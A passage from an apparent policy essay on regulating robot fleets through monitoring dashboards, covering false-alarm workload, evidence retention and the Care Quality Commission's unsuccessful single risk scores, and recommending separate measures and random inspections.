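Naik and colleagues work for Algen.AI and are describing their own product. They demonstrate it on one imaginary loan-approval assistant and don't test whether it helps auditors find faults. The system deletes raw records according to the customer's billing plan, so the evidence behind an incident report could be deleted while the report remains. They also say that the system mostly observes and alerts, and can't yet block an agent's operations. This matters less for a regulator, whose dashboard shouldn't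 control robots.

### Who would read the data

Building the software may be easier than finding people to use it. If each false alarm takes ten working days to rule out, the rate of 1.6 a month would occupy one inspector for about three-quarters of the month. Genuine alarms, audits and injury investigations would need more staff.

Reviewing alarms before acting on them reduces the workload. The team that ran the English hospital alerts withheld 52 of the 255 because the expected number of deaths was very small or the hospital had recently received the same warning. Even so, the regulator's investigations typically finished nine months after the alarm. A robot manufacturer might have replaced its software several times by then, so the regulator should be able to order the manufacturer to preserve the relevant version as soon as an alarm sounds.

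Combining all the measures into one risk score may not help a short-staffed regulator choose whom to inspect. England's Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals and care providers, combined about 150 indicators into a single score for each hospital trust. Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring?*, compared the scores with the results of 103 later inspections and found that the scores did not predict them. When they used the scores to divide the trusts into high and low risk, the classification was right 47.6% of the time, and 43 poorly performing trusts were in the low-risk group.

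The inspectors' ratings were judgements, and hospitals are far more complicated than robot fleets. But adding unlike measures into one score would be just as unwise for robots. A fleet with many cautious stops and no injuries could receive the same score as one with few stops and several broken wrists. The dashboard should keep the measures separate, and officials should inspect some fleets at random to check whether the alarms identify the right ones.

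More indicators would not make up for a lack of inspectors. An earlier tool at the Commission used hundreds of them, and critics complained about its complexity and the quality and timeliness of its data, according to *Wisdom of patients*. The Commission still planned to rely more on data as its budget shrank by 13%. In 2016 it had about 1,400 inspectors for 49,528 locations, roughly one inspector for every 35 locations.

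*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes how people who monitor compliance in air-traffic control may misinterpret the rules or lack the information to know when to intervene. A regulator with a small staff could reduce both risks by starting with four measures: injuries, falls, hours near people and robots not reporting. It could add near misses and safety stops once it had people who could check how firms count them.
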